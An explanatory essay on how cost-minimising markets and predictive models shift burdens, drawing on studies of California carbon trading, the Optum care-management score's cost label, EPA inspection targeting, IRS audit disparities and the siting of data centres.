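*Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity* (Cushing et al., 2018) compared regulated facilities' average emissions in 2011–12 with those in 2013–15, without a comparison group of unregulated facilities. After trading began, 52% of the facilities emitted more greenhouse gases within the state, 51% emitted more fine particles and 46% emitted more nitrogen oxides. A 1% change in a facility's greenhouse gas emissions tended to come with a change of about 0.66%, in the same direction, in its emissions of fine particles and nitrogen oxides.

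Cushing and colleagues looked at small census areas within 2.5 miles of a facility. Where nearby emissions of both greenhouse gases and fine particles had risen, the median area was 85% people of colour, and 45% of its residents had incomes below twice the federal poverty line. Where greenhouse gases had fallen, the figures were 68% and 36%. When they considered these characteristics together, race and low education consistently predicted increases, but poverty did not. A higher poverty rate was associated with higher odds of an increase in sulphur oxides but lower odds of an increase in fine particles or air toxics.

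Companies could comply without cutting their local emissions. Most of the state's reported reduction came from importing less electricity from high-carbon sources, such as coal plants in other states. Companies could also cover up to 8% of their emissions with offsets, which are credits for cuts made outside the market, for example in forestry. In 2013–14 they used offsets for 4.4% of the emissions they had to cover, more than four times the reduction that the cap required. About three quarters of these offsets came from projects outside California. A 2017 law reduced the limit to 4% for 2021–25 and set it at 6% for 2026–30. It also required at least half of the offsets to benefit California's environment directly.

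Hernandez-Cortes and Meng reached a more favourable conclusion about the market. They compared 106 regulated industrial facilities with 226 unregulated ones between 2008 and 2017. Because the regulated facilities were bigger and their emissions had been growing faster, the researchers tested whether the gap between the two groups' trends changed when the market opened. They estimate that between 2012 and 2017 the market cut the regulated facilities' emissions of greenhouse gases by 9% a year, fine particles by 5% and nitrogen oxides by 3%.

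They used HYSPLIT to trace the estimated emissions along more than two million paths through the air, then compared pollution in ZIP codes that California classes as disadvantaged with pollution elsewhere. The state bases this classification on pollution and social measures, including poverty but not race. The pollution gap had been widening before 2013. It then narrowed by about 7% a year for fine particles and 10% for nitrogen oxides, and by 2017 it was back to roughly its 2008 level. They got similar results when they classified ZIP codes by their Black and Hispanic share instead. The Central Valley improved most, while a cluster of disadvantaged ZIP codes in Los Angeles County got worse relative to other areas.

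The evidence that the gap stopped widening is stronger than the evidence that it narrowed. For fine particles, the change in trend was clearly significant, but the gap's decline after 2013 was not statistically significant. For nitrogen oxides, the change in trend was only marginally significant, and the decline was again not significant.

### Why the two studies disagree

One reason the findings differ is that only some studies use a comparison group. California's economy was recovering from a deep recession when the market opened, so many facilities would probably have emitted more even without it. If regulated facilities raised their emissions by 2% while similar unregulated ones raised theirs by 10%, a before-and-after study would show an increase of 2%, and a study with a comparison group would show a cut of 8 percentage points relative to the unregulated ones. Both figures would be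 correct, but only the second estimates the market's effect. Cushing and colleagues describe how emissions changed near people's homes, but their data can't show that trading caused the changes.

The two teams also measured exposure differently. When Hernandez-Cortes and Meng replaced the wind model with circles of 1.6, 4 or 10 km around each facility, some of their estimates changed sign. Pollution from every regulated facility in their sample reached both disadvantaged and other areas, so treating it as purely local assigns much of it to the wrong people.

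The studies also covered different facilities. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng left out refineries and power plants because other climate policies also applied to them, and dropped the largest remaining emitters to make the two groups more comparable. The remaining facilities accounted for only 5% of the state's reported greenhouse gases. *Environmental Justice and Carbon Pricing* (2023) criticises the omission and describes five refineries and gas-fired power plants with large increases in carbon emissions. People of colour made up 58% to 88% of the population around them, and each facility increased its emissions of at least one major co-pollutant. Five facilities can't establish an average effect, but the smaller sample excluded facilities of this kind. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng report similar results when they add the missing facilities, though they concede that they can't then separate the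 market's effect from that of the other policies.

The most serious objection, made by Ash and Pastor (2023) in *Not So Clear*, is that the main analysis estimates a single percentage cut and applies it to every regulated facility. Suppose disadvantaged areas start with 10 units of pollution and other areas with 6. A 10% cut everywhere leaves 9 and 5.4, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 3.6. The calculation would show a smaller gap even if all the real cuts had happened upwind of richer areas. Critics worry about trading because it is supposed to make some plants cut more than others, and applying an equal percentage cut rules out that difference.

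Hernandez-Cortes and Meng also tested a version in which the percentage varied with a facility's size, and it barely changed their results. Ash and Pastor reply that size is a poor guide to who lives nearby, because disadvantaged communities tend to have several facilities close together rather than one huge one. They prefer a method that compares facilities by the share of people of colour living downwind. Research using that method found that toxic emissions had improved in communities of colour relative to others. This result was also favourable to the market, though it covered a different set of pollutants.

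The data are also disputed. Ash and Pastor checked with state agencies which facilities the market covered, and reran the analysis without 34 facilities that had stopped reporting before it opened. The estimated fall in greenhouse gases after 2013, relative to unregulated facilities, shrank from about 11 percentage points a year to 1.5, which was not statistically significant. For fine particles, it shrank from 3.9 to 0.8. The slowdown in greenhouse gases when the market opened was about half as large as in the original analysis, but still significant. Ash and Pastor call the effect on environmental justice "an unsettled empirical question". That seems right, because the study with the better method for isolating the market's effect partly assumed how the cuts were distributed, and the study that measured actual local changes can't show what caused them.

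### Where the cheap cuts are

The California evidence is compatible with a narrower pollution gap between poor and other areas across the state and, at the same time, worse air in particular neighbourhoods. It does not support the idea that minimising cost always pushes pollution toward the poor. The outcome depends on where emissions can be cut at the lowest cost. Trading will clean up poor areas first if they contain most of the old, dirty plants that are easy to improve, but if the plants there are the hardest to fix, their owners will buy permits instead. An operator who gave the same problem to an optimiser would face the same uncertainty, but might know each plant's costs and could then work out who would lose before acting.

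A regulator can limit the damage without knowing those costs. RECLAIM split the region into a coastal zone, where pollution tended to be worse, and an inland zone. Coastal facilities could buy permits only from each other, while inland facilities could buy from either zone. In the two-plant example, a similar rule would let the poor neighbourhood's plant sell permits but not buy them. If cuts were more expensive at that plant, it would have to make all 40 tons itself, and the total cost would rise from $2,460 to $3,280. If cuts were cheaper there, it would still cut 60 tons and sell its spare permits, and the rule would add no cost. In that second case, requiring equal cuts at both plants would be worse for the poor neighbourhood, because its plant would cut 40 tons instead of 60.

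California's carbon market began without zones. Instead, the state required a quarter of the revenue from permit sales to go to climate projects in or benefiting disadvantaged communities. In 2025 it extended the programme to 2045 and renamed it Cap-and-Invest. This spending can compensate a neighbourhood for a plant that keeps polluting, but it does not change which plants can save money by buying permits instead of cutting emissions.

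## A health-care score that used cost to stand for need

In the waste-site and emissions cases, companies, officials and markets did the cost-cutting. The best-documented case of a deployed algorithm shifting harm by using cost as a proxy comes from US health care, where hospitals used a score that predicted patients' medical costs to decide who needed extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

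### The programme and the label

High-risk care management programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to help choose patients. Such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

The tool in the study predicted a patient's total medical spending for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs. It also used age and sex, but not race. At the hospital studied, the programme automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for enrolment. Patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

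Label choice, the decision about which outcome a model learns to predict, matters most when nobody can measure the real goal directly. No database records how much care a patient needs. Spending is a convenient substitute because insurers already record it and sicker people generally cost more. Spending was also the industry's usual choice, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

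### Two equally sick patients

Suppose Anna and Beth have the same four chronic illnesses. Anna lives near a hospital and sees specialists regularly, so her care costs $3,000 a year per illness. Beth has no car and can't easily leave work, so she misses appointments and her care costs $2,000 per illness. A simple model predicts that each woman's care will cost the same next year as last year, and the programme takes anyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000.

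| Patient | Illnesses | Last year's cost | Predicted cost | Actual cost next year | Extra help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | Yes |
| Beth | 4 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | No |

Both predictions are exactly right, so an accuracy test would find nothing wrong. But Beth would need six illnesses to qualify, while Anna needs only four. If the developer had trained the model to predict illnesses instead, the two women would have the same score.

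If Anna is white and Beth is Black, deleting race from the data changes nothing, because the model never used it. Researchers call this "fairness through unawareness". Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus criticise it in a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. They point out that treatment people can't get is by definition cheaper. Obermeyer and others later wrote a guide to such problems, which *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes. They warn that if the target is a biased proxy, the algorithm "will be biased *regardless* of the input variables you include". With a good target, they add, race might even be a useful input.

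The spending score had no race variable to remove, unlike some other medical tools, which used race explicitly. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from those tools.

Removing other inputs can also help. If the model in the example used only the diagnoses, it would predict $10,000 for both women. Each prediction would be off by $2,000, but the women would be ranked equally. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) tested this idea on the real case by training simple and complex models to predict cost, then checking how well they identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. The paper concludes that when developers have only a proxy label, leaving out some predictors can improve both accuracy and equity.

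### What the study measured

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All had insurance. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, a combination that outsiders rarely get.

Their main test was calibration, which asks whether people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome regardless of race. If R is the score, Y is the outcome and E means the average, a score is calibrated by race when

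E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white].

Black and white patients with similar scores had similar health-care costs the following year. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

The score failed as a measure of health because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where automatic enrolment began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

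The two results are consistent because the hospital's Black patients received less care for the same illness. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

Counting how many Black patients qualified would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cutoff, so they appeared to be over-represented. But they were also much sicker, averaging 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use.

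The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers got this figure from a simulation, without retraining a model, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the effect of changing the label. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. To do this, they used patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict, which nobody would know in advance. They also moved only Black patients in and only white patients out, so a very sick white patient below the cutoff stayed out.

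### Changing the label

To see how the label affected the results, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict, and none used race. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest. In it, "avoidable costs" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

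| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The new group accounted for noticeably less of total spending but almost as much of the avoidable spending. This weakens the financial case for the original label, because care management programmes mainly try to prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and they often increase spending on services such as primary care. A hospital that cared only about money might therefore have done better with avoidable cost as the label, which would also have brought in more Black patients.

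Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking people at random with similar scores would have made the Black share 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Enrolling the same number of patients, but choosing those with the worst predicted health, would have made it 29.2%.

A health label has problems of its own, because patients who rarely see a doctor may never get a diagnosis. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows this with a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed someone with diabetes. The model underestimates the risk of actually having the disease for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A count of recorded conditions could have the same flaw, so training the care score to predict that count instead of cost probably reduces the bias without eliminating it.

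### What has happened since

The paper did not name the product, but press reports soon identified it as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. Before publication, the researchers had contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. In that group, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was an experimental result, which they planned to build on in a future version of the product.

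On 25 October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, according to Government Technology. UnitedHealth replied that the model predicted cost well, which the study had also found. The disagreement was over whether predicted cost was the right basis for allocating care.

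*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the case as an example of a system that was lawful but still wrong. New York regulators, however, called the results "unlawful in New York", whether intentional or not, in a letter quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

Other companies were slower to respond publicly. Eight leading health insurers declined to comment on the findings, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. In 2020 Milliman, an actuarial firm that sells risk scores, tested its own models for the same kind of bias. In July 2024 New York told insurers to test their AI systems for bias and look for less biased alternatives. As described in Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, the rules apply to underwriting and pricing, not to choosing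 who gets extra care.

In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) used this case to test a way of spotting a bad label early. For 1,024 patients, balanced by race, they estimated how many examples a small neural network would need to learn the patterns in each group's data. When total cost defined who was high-risk, the estimates for Black and white patients differed by nearly 40%, a sign that the label was selecting different kinds of patient. The difference was not statistically significant when chronic conditions defined who was high-risk.

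*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) fitted new models and confirmed that training on health instead of cost reduced the racial gap in prediction errors. The gap fell by about 0.47 conditions per patient, when the average patient had 1.35. The paper also found that the cost-trained model overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, an error that a check on race alone would have missed. The health-trained model did not show this gap.

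It is harder to tell how much practice has changed. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, argues that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight needed to detect inequity. US federal requirements are also narrowing, and the health department has repealed its rule on neutral policies that burden one race more than another. The software is still often designed around financial goals. In KFF's interview *AI* (2026), Toyin Ajayi, chief executive of the care company Cityblock Health, says roughly 60% of health AI investment goes to billing, coding and risk adjustment.

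### How far the analogy goes

Low costs also put people at a disadvantage when a waste company chooses a site, because it looks for places where its costs will be low and brings a hazard to the people there. In the care programme, people with low expected costs missed out on help because the programme looked for those whose costs would be high. The health case is easier to fix because the hospital had other labels in its own records, while a waste company has to take the price of land into account.

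The harm also fell on individual patients, who missed a service, and two neighbours could have had very different scores. A landfill, by contrast, affects everyone nearby. Researchers have since adapted the study's methods to audit California's neighbourhood pollution rankings, but the original study contains no evidence about neighbourhoods.

Obermeyer and colleagues also did not measure how much illness resulted from the missed places. Like the hospital, they assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most. They checked that the programme had no large effect on their health measures within the year, because a large effect would have distorted their comparison. Their evidence that the score ranked patients unfairly is strong, but it does not show how much worse off the excluded patients were.

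The study measured race but not income. Poverty probably explains part of the spending gap, since insured people can still struggle with transport, childcare or time off work. Race may also matter directly. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. If poverty is an important cause, the score would also have underestimated poor white patients' needs, but the study did not test this. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* offers some evidence from other medical software, citing studies in which models predicting intensive-care deaths, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks performed worse for people of lower socioeconomic status. But worse performance can mean errors in either direction, so these results do not establish that the models underestimated poor patients'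 needs.

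## Choosing whom to inspect: water permits and tax returns

Regulators with too few inspectors face the same label-choice problem as the hospital. They can train a model to predict which sites will break a rule, which will break it worst, or which will break one rule rather than another, and each target produces a different inspection list. Researchers have studied this choice for water pollution permits, mostly by simulation on real records, and for US tax audits, where they measured what the government did and then simulated alternatives.

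### Any violation or the worst ones

Under the US Clean Water Act, a facility that discharges from a pipe into a river or lake needs a permit limiting what it can release. Federal and state agencies regulate more than 300,000 facilities under the Act and inspect fewer than 10% of them each year, according to Stanford News (2018). Elinor Benami and two colleagues trained a model to predict which facilities would fail an inspection. They estimated that sending inspectors to the riskiest ones could uncover more than seven times as many violations as existing practice.

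That estimate assumes inspectors can go anywhere in the country, but 47 states run their own permit programmes, and a state with few likely violators can't simply lend its inspectors to another. When the researchers allowed for differences in state budgets and gave every facility some minimum chance of a visit, the number of violations found only doubled.

Finding more violations also doesn't necessarily stop more pollution. *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance* (Benami, Whitaker and colleagues, 2021) examines a national initiative by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to halve the rate of "significant noncompliance" by 2022. A facility is in significant noncompliance if, within two quarters, it exceeds its limit for a pollutant four times by any amount, or twice by a set margin. The margin is 40% for conventional pollutants such as nitrogen and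 20% for toxic ones such as most metals.

Once a facility is in the category, the size of its violation makes no difference to the EPA's target, even though sizes vary widely. Among facilities with individual permits that were in violation and reported nitrogen, the half with the smallest overages accounted for 1.8% of the total percentage over the limit, while a single permit accounted for 40%.

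Suppose one plant has a 95% chance of a violation but would go only 50% over its limit, while another has a 70% chance and would go 400% over. An inspector who wants to reduce the number of violators should visit the first plant, but one who wants to reduce pollution should visit the second, because its expected overage is 280%, compared with about 48% at the first.

Benami and colleagues trained one model for each purpose, using the same 27 inputs. For severity, they added up each facility's overages after dividing each one by the margin for its type of pollutant:

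E = Σ pᵢ/40 + Σ pⱼ/20

Here pᵢ is the percentage over the limit for a conventional pollutant, and pⱼ is the percentage over the limit for a toxic one. Exceeding the limit by 80% therefore adds 2 to the score for nitrogen and 4 for a toxic metal. Each model then picked 1,392 facilities.

| | Picked for likelihood of a violation | Picked for severity |
|---|---|---|
| Share in significant noncompliance | 97% | 87% |
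| Average overage, all pollutants combined | 116 | 210 |
| Minority share of the local population | 16.7% | 19% |
| Median local household income | $57,000–58,000 | $57,000–58,000 |
| People per square mile within three miles | About 400 | Nearly 700 |

The lists had only about half their facilities in common. The list based on likelihood had smaller plants in whiter, more rural areas. But the racial difference was modest and the income difference was not significant, so this is not evidence that the EPA's target disadvantaged the poor.

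Better predictions would not have removed the difference. When Benami and colleagues used actual rather than predicted violations, 18.7% of the facilities picked for the most severe violations were in areas that an EPA screening tool flags as vulnerable, compared with 13.5% of those picked for any significant violation. The severity score is a rough guide to harm, because it treats 150 units against a limit of 100 the same as 1,500 against a limit of 1,000, and doesn't account for the type of pollutant or the number of people living downstream.

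### The permits that didn't count

The initiative covered only individual permits, which a state writes for one facility. It left out about 37,800 facilities with general permits, which cover many similar dischargers, because the federal rule on electronic reporting did not yet require states to submit data on those facilities.

The kind of permit a plant holds depends largely on its state. General permits covered 42% of sewage treatment plants, and the neighbouring states of Virginia and North Carolina classified similar plants differently. The average minority share was 24% around facilities with general permits and about 19% around those with individual permits. Median incomes were slightly higher around the excluded facilities, so the burden was again associated with race and not poverty.

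Officials, not an algorithm, made this decision, and a better algorithm could not have corrected it, because a model can't rank a facility that isn't on the list. A zoning map similarly limits where an optimiser can put a waste site.

### What the EPA actually uses

Both water studies only simulated inspections. EPA's AI strategy (EPA, 2025) lists enforcement targeting as a "proof-of-concept model" as of August 2024. The University of Chicago's E&E Lab, which works with the agency, says its model for Clean Water Act inspections is still in development.

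Machine learning has gone further in hazardous waste inspections, where the EPA adopted a model nationwide after a field test. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* describes the model, which predicts where inspectors will find severe violations. Its developers expected a 46% increase in the share of inspections that found one. The national field test compared the model's choices with the EPA's own, and the increase was 79%, or 82% by the lab's account. The model ranks large producers of hazardous waste, and it is the only AI use that the EPA classes as both high-impact and deployed, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026).

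This is strong evidence that the model finds violations. But a hit rate doesn't measure who lives near the sites that inspectors visit or those they now skip, which is the question Benami and colleagues' simulation raises.

The ranking matters more when inspections are scarce. EDGI's *EPA's Enforcement Performance Under Trump Takes Historic Dive* reports that every type of inspection it covers fell in 2025. The agency's annual report, EPA (2026), describes its compliance monitoring as continuing at a high level.

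### Who gets a tax audit

When inspectors skip a polluting plant, its neighbours stay exposed, so ranking the plant low can hurt them. A tax audit mostly burdens the person being audited, so the harm comes from being ranked high.

Many of these audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements the wages of low- and middle-income workers and pays them the difference if it exceeds the tax they owe. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has devoted at least 40% of its recent individual audits to people who claim it. The high rate goes back to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit's funding in return for tougher enforcement. About two thirds of these audits start before the IRS pays the refund, which it then typically freezes until the audit ends.

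Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from name and neighbourhood, then calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. One method counts someone with a 70% probability as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one, which tends to understate the gap. The other fits a straight line relating audit rates to that probability, which tends to overstate it. They confirmed the direction of both errors using North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race.

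The true figure should lie between the two estimates, so the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The gap appears at every income level but is largest among people poor enough to qualify for the EITC.

In the researchers' main breakdown, around 70% of the gap arises because the IRS audits Black claimants of the credit more often than other claimants, although that share ranges from 32% to 83% in other breakdowns. Only about a fifth arises because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often and the IRS audits claimants over four times as often as other people. Deliberate discrimination is an unlikely cause, because software selects most of these returns and race is not an input. Differences in unpaid tax cannot explain the whole gap, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who owed similar amounts.

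### Which unpaid tax counts

The main selection program targets people who claim refundable credits they don't qualify for. To test whether this target mattered, Elzayn and colleagues simulated audit selection with other targets, using nearly 72,000 returns that the IRS had chosen at random for research audits. In each simulation, the IRS audits 1.45% of EITC claimants, its actual rate.

| How the IRS selects EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black |
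|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted unpaid tax of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true unpaid tax of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target from credit overclaims to all unpaid tax reverses the gap. Most large credit overclaims involve a child whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim. Such errors appeared on 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of other claimants'. The researchers suggest that family structure contributes to this difference. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child.

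The largest sums of unpaid tax come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately non-Black. An overclaim can't exceed the maximum credit, but the tax owed on hidden income has no such limit, so a system that selects returns by total unpaid tax picks these business owners first.

This choice differs from the one in the water study, which compared the likelihood of a violation with its size. Elzayn and colleagues also tested that distinction and found no evidence that it substantially drove the racial gap. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), which examines how the effects of audit models vary by income rather than race, notes that the IRS's algorithm has historically predicted whether a taxpayer misreported anything.

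The target doesn't account for the whole gap. If the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed the most in credits, the difference in audit rates would have been about 1.1 percentage points, but the actual difference was almost 2. Some of the rest may come from poor proxies. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a child belongs on a return, and records for children claimed by Black taxpayers are more likely to lack information about the father.

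### Cheap audits

Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS an average of $369.70 in staff time. Auditing any other EITC return costs an average of $23.09, largely because the IRS can do it by post. Selecting returns by total predicted unpaid tax instead of predicted credit overclaims would raise the share of audits that fall on these business returns from 3% to 93%, and the average cost per audit from about $33 to $345. The average unpaid tax on the selected returns would rise from $5,952 to $10,164.

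Each audit would therefore cost about $310 more and find about $4,200 more in tax, which is well worth it for an agency that wants to maximise revenue minus costs. But an agency with a fixed budget might rank tax returns by the tax found per dollar of staff time. On these averages, the cheaper audits find roughly $180 per dollar and the expensive ones about $30. Telling the IRS to be efficient could therefore lead it to audit either group, depending on whether "efficient" means the most revenue after costs or the most tax found per dollar spent.

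Elzayn and colleagues tested a less extreme limit by keeping the share of expensive audits at its current level. With this limit, targeting all unpaid tax selected more Black taxpayers than it did without the limit, but the racial gap was still smaller than it is now.

The cheapest audits are those in which the taxpayer never replies and the IRS simply denies the credit. Failing to reply doesn't prove that the taxpayer was ineligible, and it is more common among Black taxpayers. A waste company saves money in much the same way when it looks for a community that is unlikely to sue.

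Across the whole population, the case for auditing richer people is stronger. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) uses the IRS's detailed internal accounts to estimate that an extra dollar spent on auditing people above the 90th income percentile brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes.

The IRS commissioner wrote to Senator Ron Wyden about the audit disparities in September 2023. According to Elzayn and colleagues, the agency plans to study whether it can check more business income and deductions by post, which would make those audits cheaper. Congress does not require the IRS to put credit overclaims ahead of other unpaid tax, so the agency could change the target on its own. The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has.

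Staffing cuts have since made such a change harder. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025 and that its chief is now promoting an "AI-first IRS". *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the agency already has hundreds of uses for AI and has not assessed the risks of some of them. Complex audits need experienced examiners, so an agency that is short of them has more reason to choose returns it can check by post.

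### Violations that nobody looked for

Inspection records can make any of these targets misleading because they mostly contain violations from places where someone looked. Suppose two districts each have 100 plants, 20 of which are breaking the rules. Inspectors visit 10 plants in District A and 40 in District B, and find 2 violators in A and 8 in B.

A model that treats every uninspected plant as compliant would put the violation rate at 2% in A and 8% in B, although the true rate is 20% in both. If the agency responds by sending all 50 inspectors to B the next year, they will find about 10 violators there and none in A, and the new data will seem to confirm the model. Using violations per inspection avoids the initial mistake, since that rate is 20% in both districts. But once inspectors stop visiting A, the agency won't notice if compliance gets worse there.

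Self-reported data can mislead in a similar way. About 10.5% of facilities with individual water permits had a significant discharge violation on record, compared with 3% of those with general permits. But 27% of the general permit holders were in significant noncompliance for failing to submit their discharge reports, and a facility that submits no readings can't have a recorded discharge violation. Benami and colleagues believe that the true rate of significant discharge violations among general permit holders is probably much higher.

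Complaints from the public may not fill the gap. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) cites a national Chinese dataset in which the number of environmental complaints varied with local income and internet access, and inspectors could not verify about a quarter of the complaints. It also cites a policing simulation in which differences in how often people reported crime shifted the predicted hotspots toward areas that reported more.

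Whether this feedback hurts poor communities depends on where inspectors have gone in the past. If they have neglected poor areas, a model trained on their records may continue the neglect. The IRS has concentrated enforcement on EITC claimants, so the same process could keep producing evidence against them while wealthier people's errors stay out of the data.

The usual remedy is to set aside some inspections for places chosen at random, or at least to guarantee every site some chance of a visit. An agency that does this misses some violations it could have found by following the model. The developers of the hazardous waste model had data on only about 2% of sites, so they ran a field test instead of relying on past records. The IRS's random research audits made up about 2% of its audits for 2014, and without them Elzayn and colleagues could not have estimated what audits would find under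 a different target.

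## Data centres: where they are built and where computing is sent

AI causes pollution through data centres, the warehouses full of servers that run it. Most of the pollution comes from the power plants that supply their electricity, and some comes from their backup diesel generators. Two decisions affect who breathes it. People in companies and local governments choose where to build each data centre. Once a company has several running, software can assign computing jobs among them from hour to hour. Researchers can count who lives near real data centres, but the evidence on the software's effects comes from simulations.

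### Who lives near data centres

The Multiracial Democracy Project's *Redlining in the Age of AI* (2026), a study from George Washington University and American University, looked at 5,291 data centres and about 81,000 census tracts. The odds of hosting a data centre were 2.2 times as high in majority-Black tracts as in white tracts in the same state (Gault, 2026, *Black Neighborhoods Are Twice as Likely To House a Data Center*). The figure was 2.6 for majority-Hispanic tracts and 4.2 for majority-Asian ones. Racial gaps persisted after the researchers controlled for household income, education, land costs and closeness to major transmission lines.

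Dhanaraj Thakur, one of the researchers, doubts that developers deliberately built in communities of colour. The study instead gives a historical explanation, which is that data centres need to be near transmission lines, and these often run through majority-Black neighbourhoods. This explains only part of the pattern, because the gaps remained after the researchers accounted for the lines.

*Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* (Hampton and Nost, 2025), a study for the research group Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, covered 550 data centres that the EPA regulates, just under 10% of the US total. About 4 million people live within a mile of one. Compared with the national median, these neighbourhoods tended to have more people of colour, but usually not more low-income residents. They also had dirtier air, especially where more people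 of colour lived. The pollution figures include every source, so they don't show how much the data centres added. Tech Policy Press' *Data Center Boom Risks Health of Already Vulnerable Communities* found that clusters of data centres in California overlap with places where public health is already poor. This overlap also doesn't show how much the data centres contributed to the poor health.

Race and income can diverge like this because many data centres are in and around big cities, where suburbs can be both racially mixed and well off. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) matched data centres to the 2020 characteristics of their census tracts.

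| Tracts | Median income | In poverty | Non-Hispanic white | Rural | People per sq km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre opened 2010–23 | $95,200 | 14% | 50% | 8% | 1,534 |
| Data centre opened 2024–25 | $112,900 | 9% | 55% | 22% | 610 |
| Data centre planned for 2026–30 | $91,600 | 11% | 60% | 41% | 383 |
| No data centre | About $85,700 | 14% | 58% | About 23% | About 2,080 |

Census tracts that received a data centre between 2010 and 2023 were less white than the rest of the country, but their median income was almost $10,000 higher. The sites planned for 2026–30 are more rural and slightly whiter than average. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues conclude that data centres, unlike many other unwelcome facilities, are not systematically being built in poorer or less white places. Their figures for planned sites rely on companies' announcements, and many of those projects will never open.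 If all of them opened, data centres would use more than three times as much electricity in 2030 as the consultancy McKinsey has projected.

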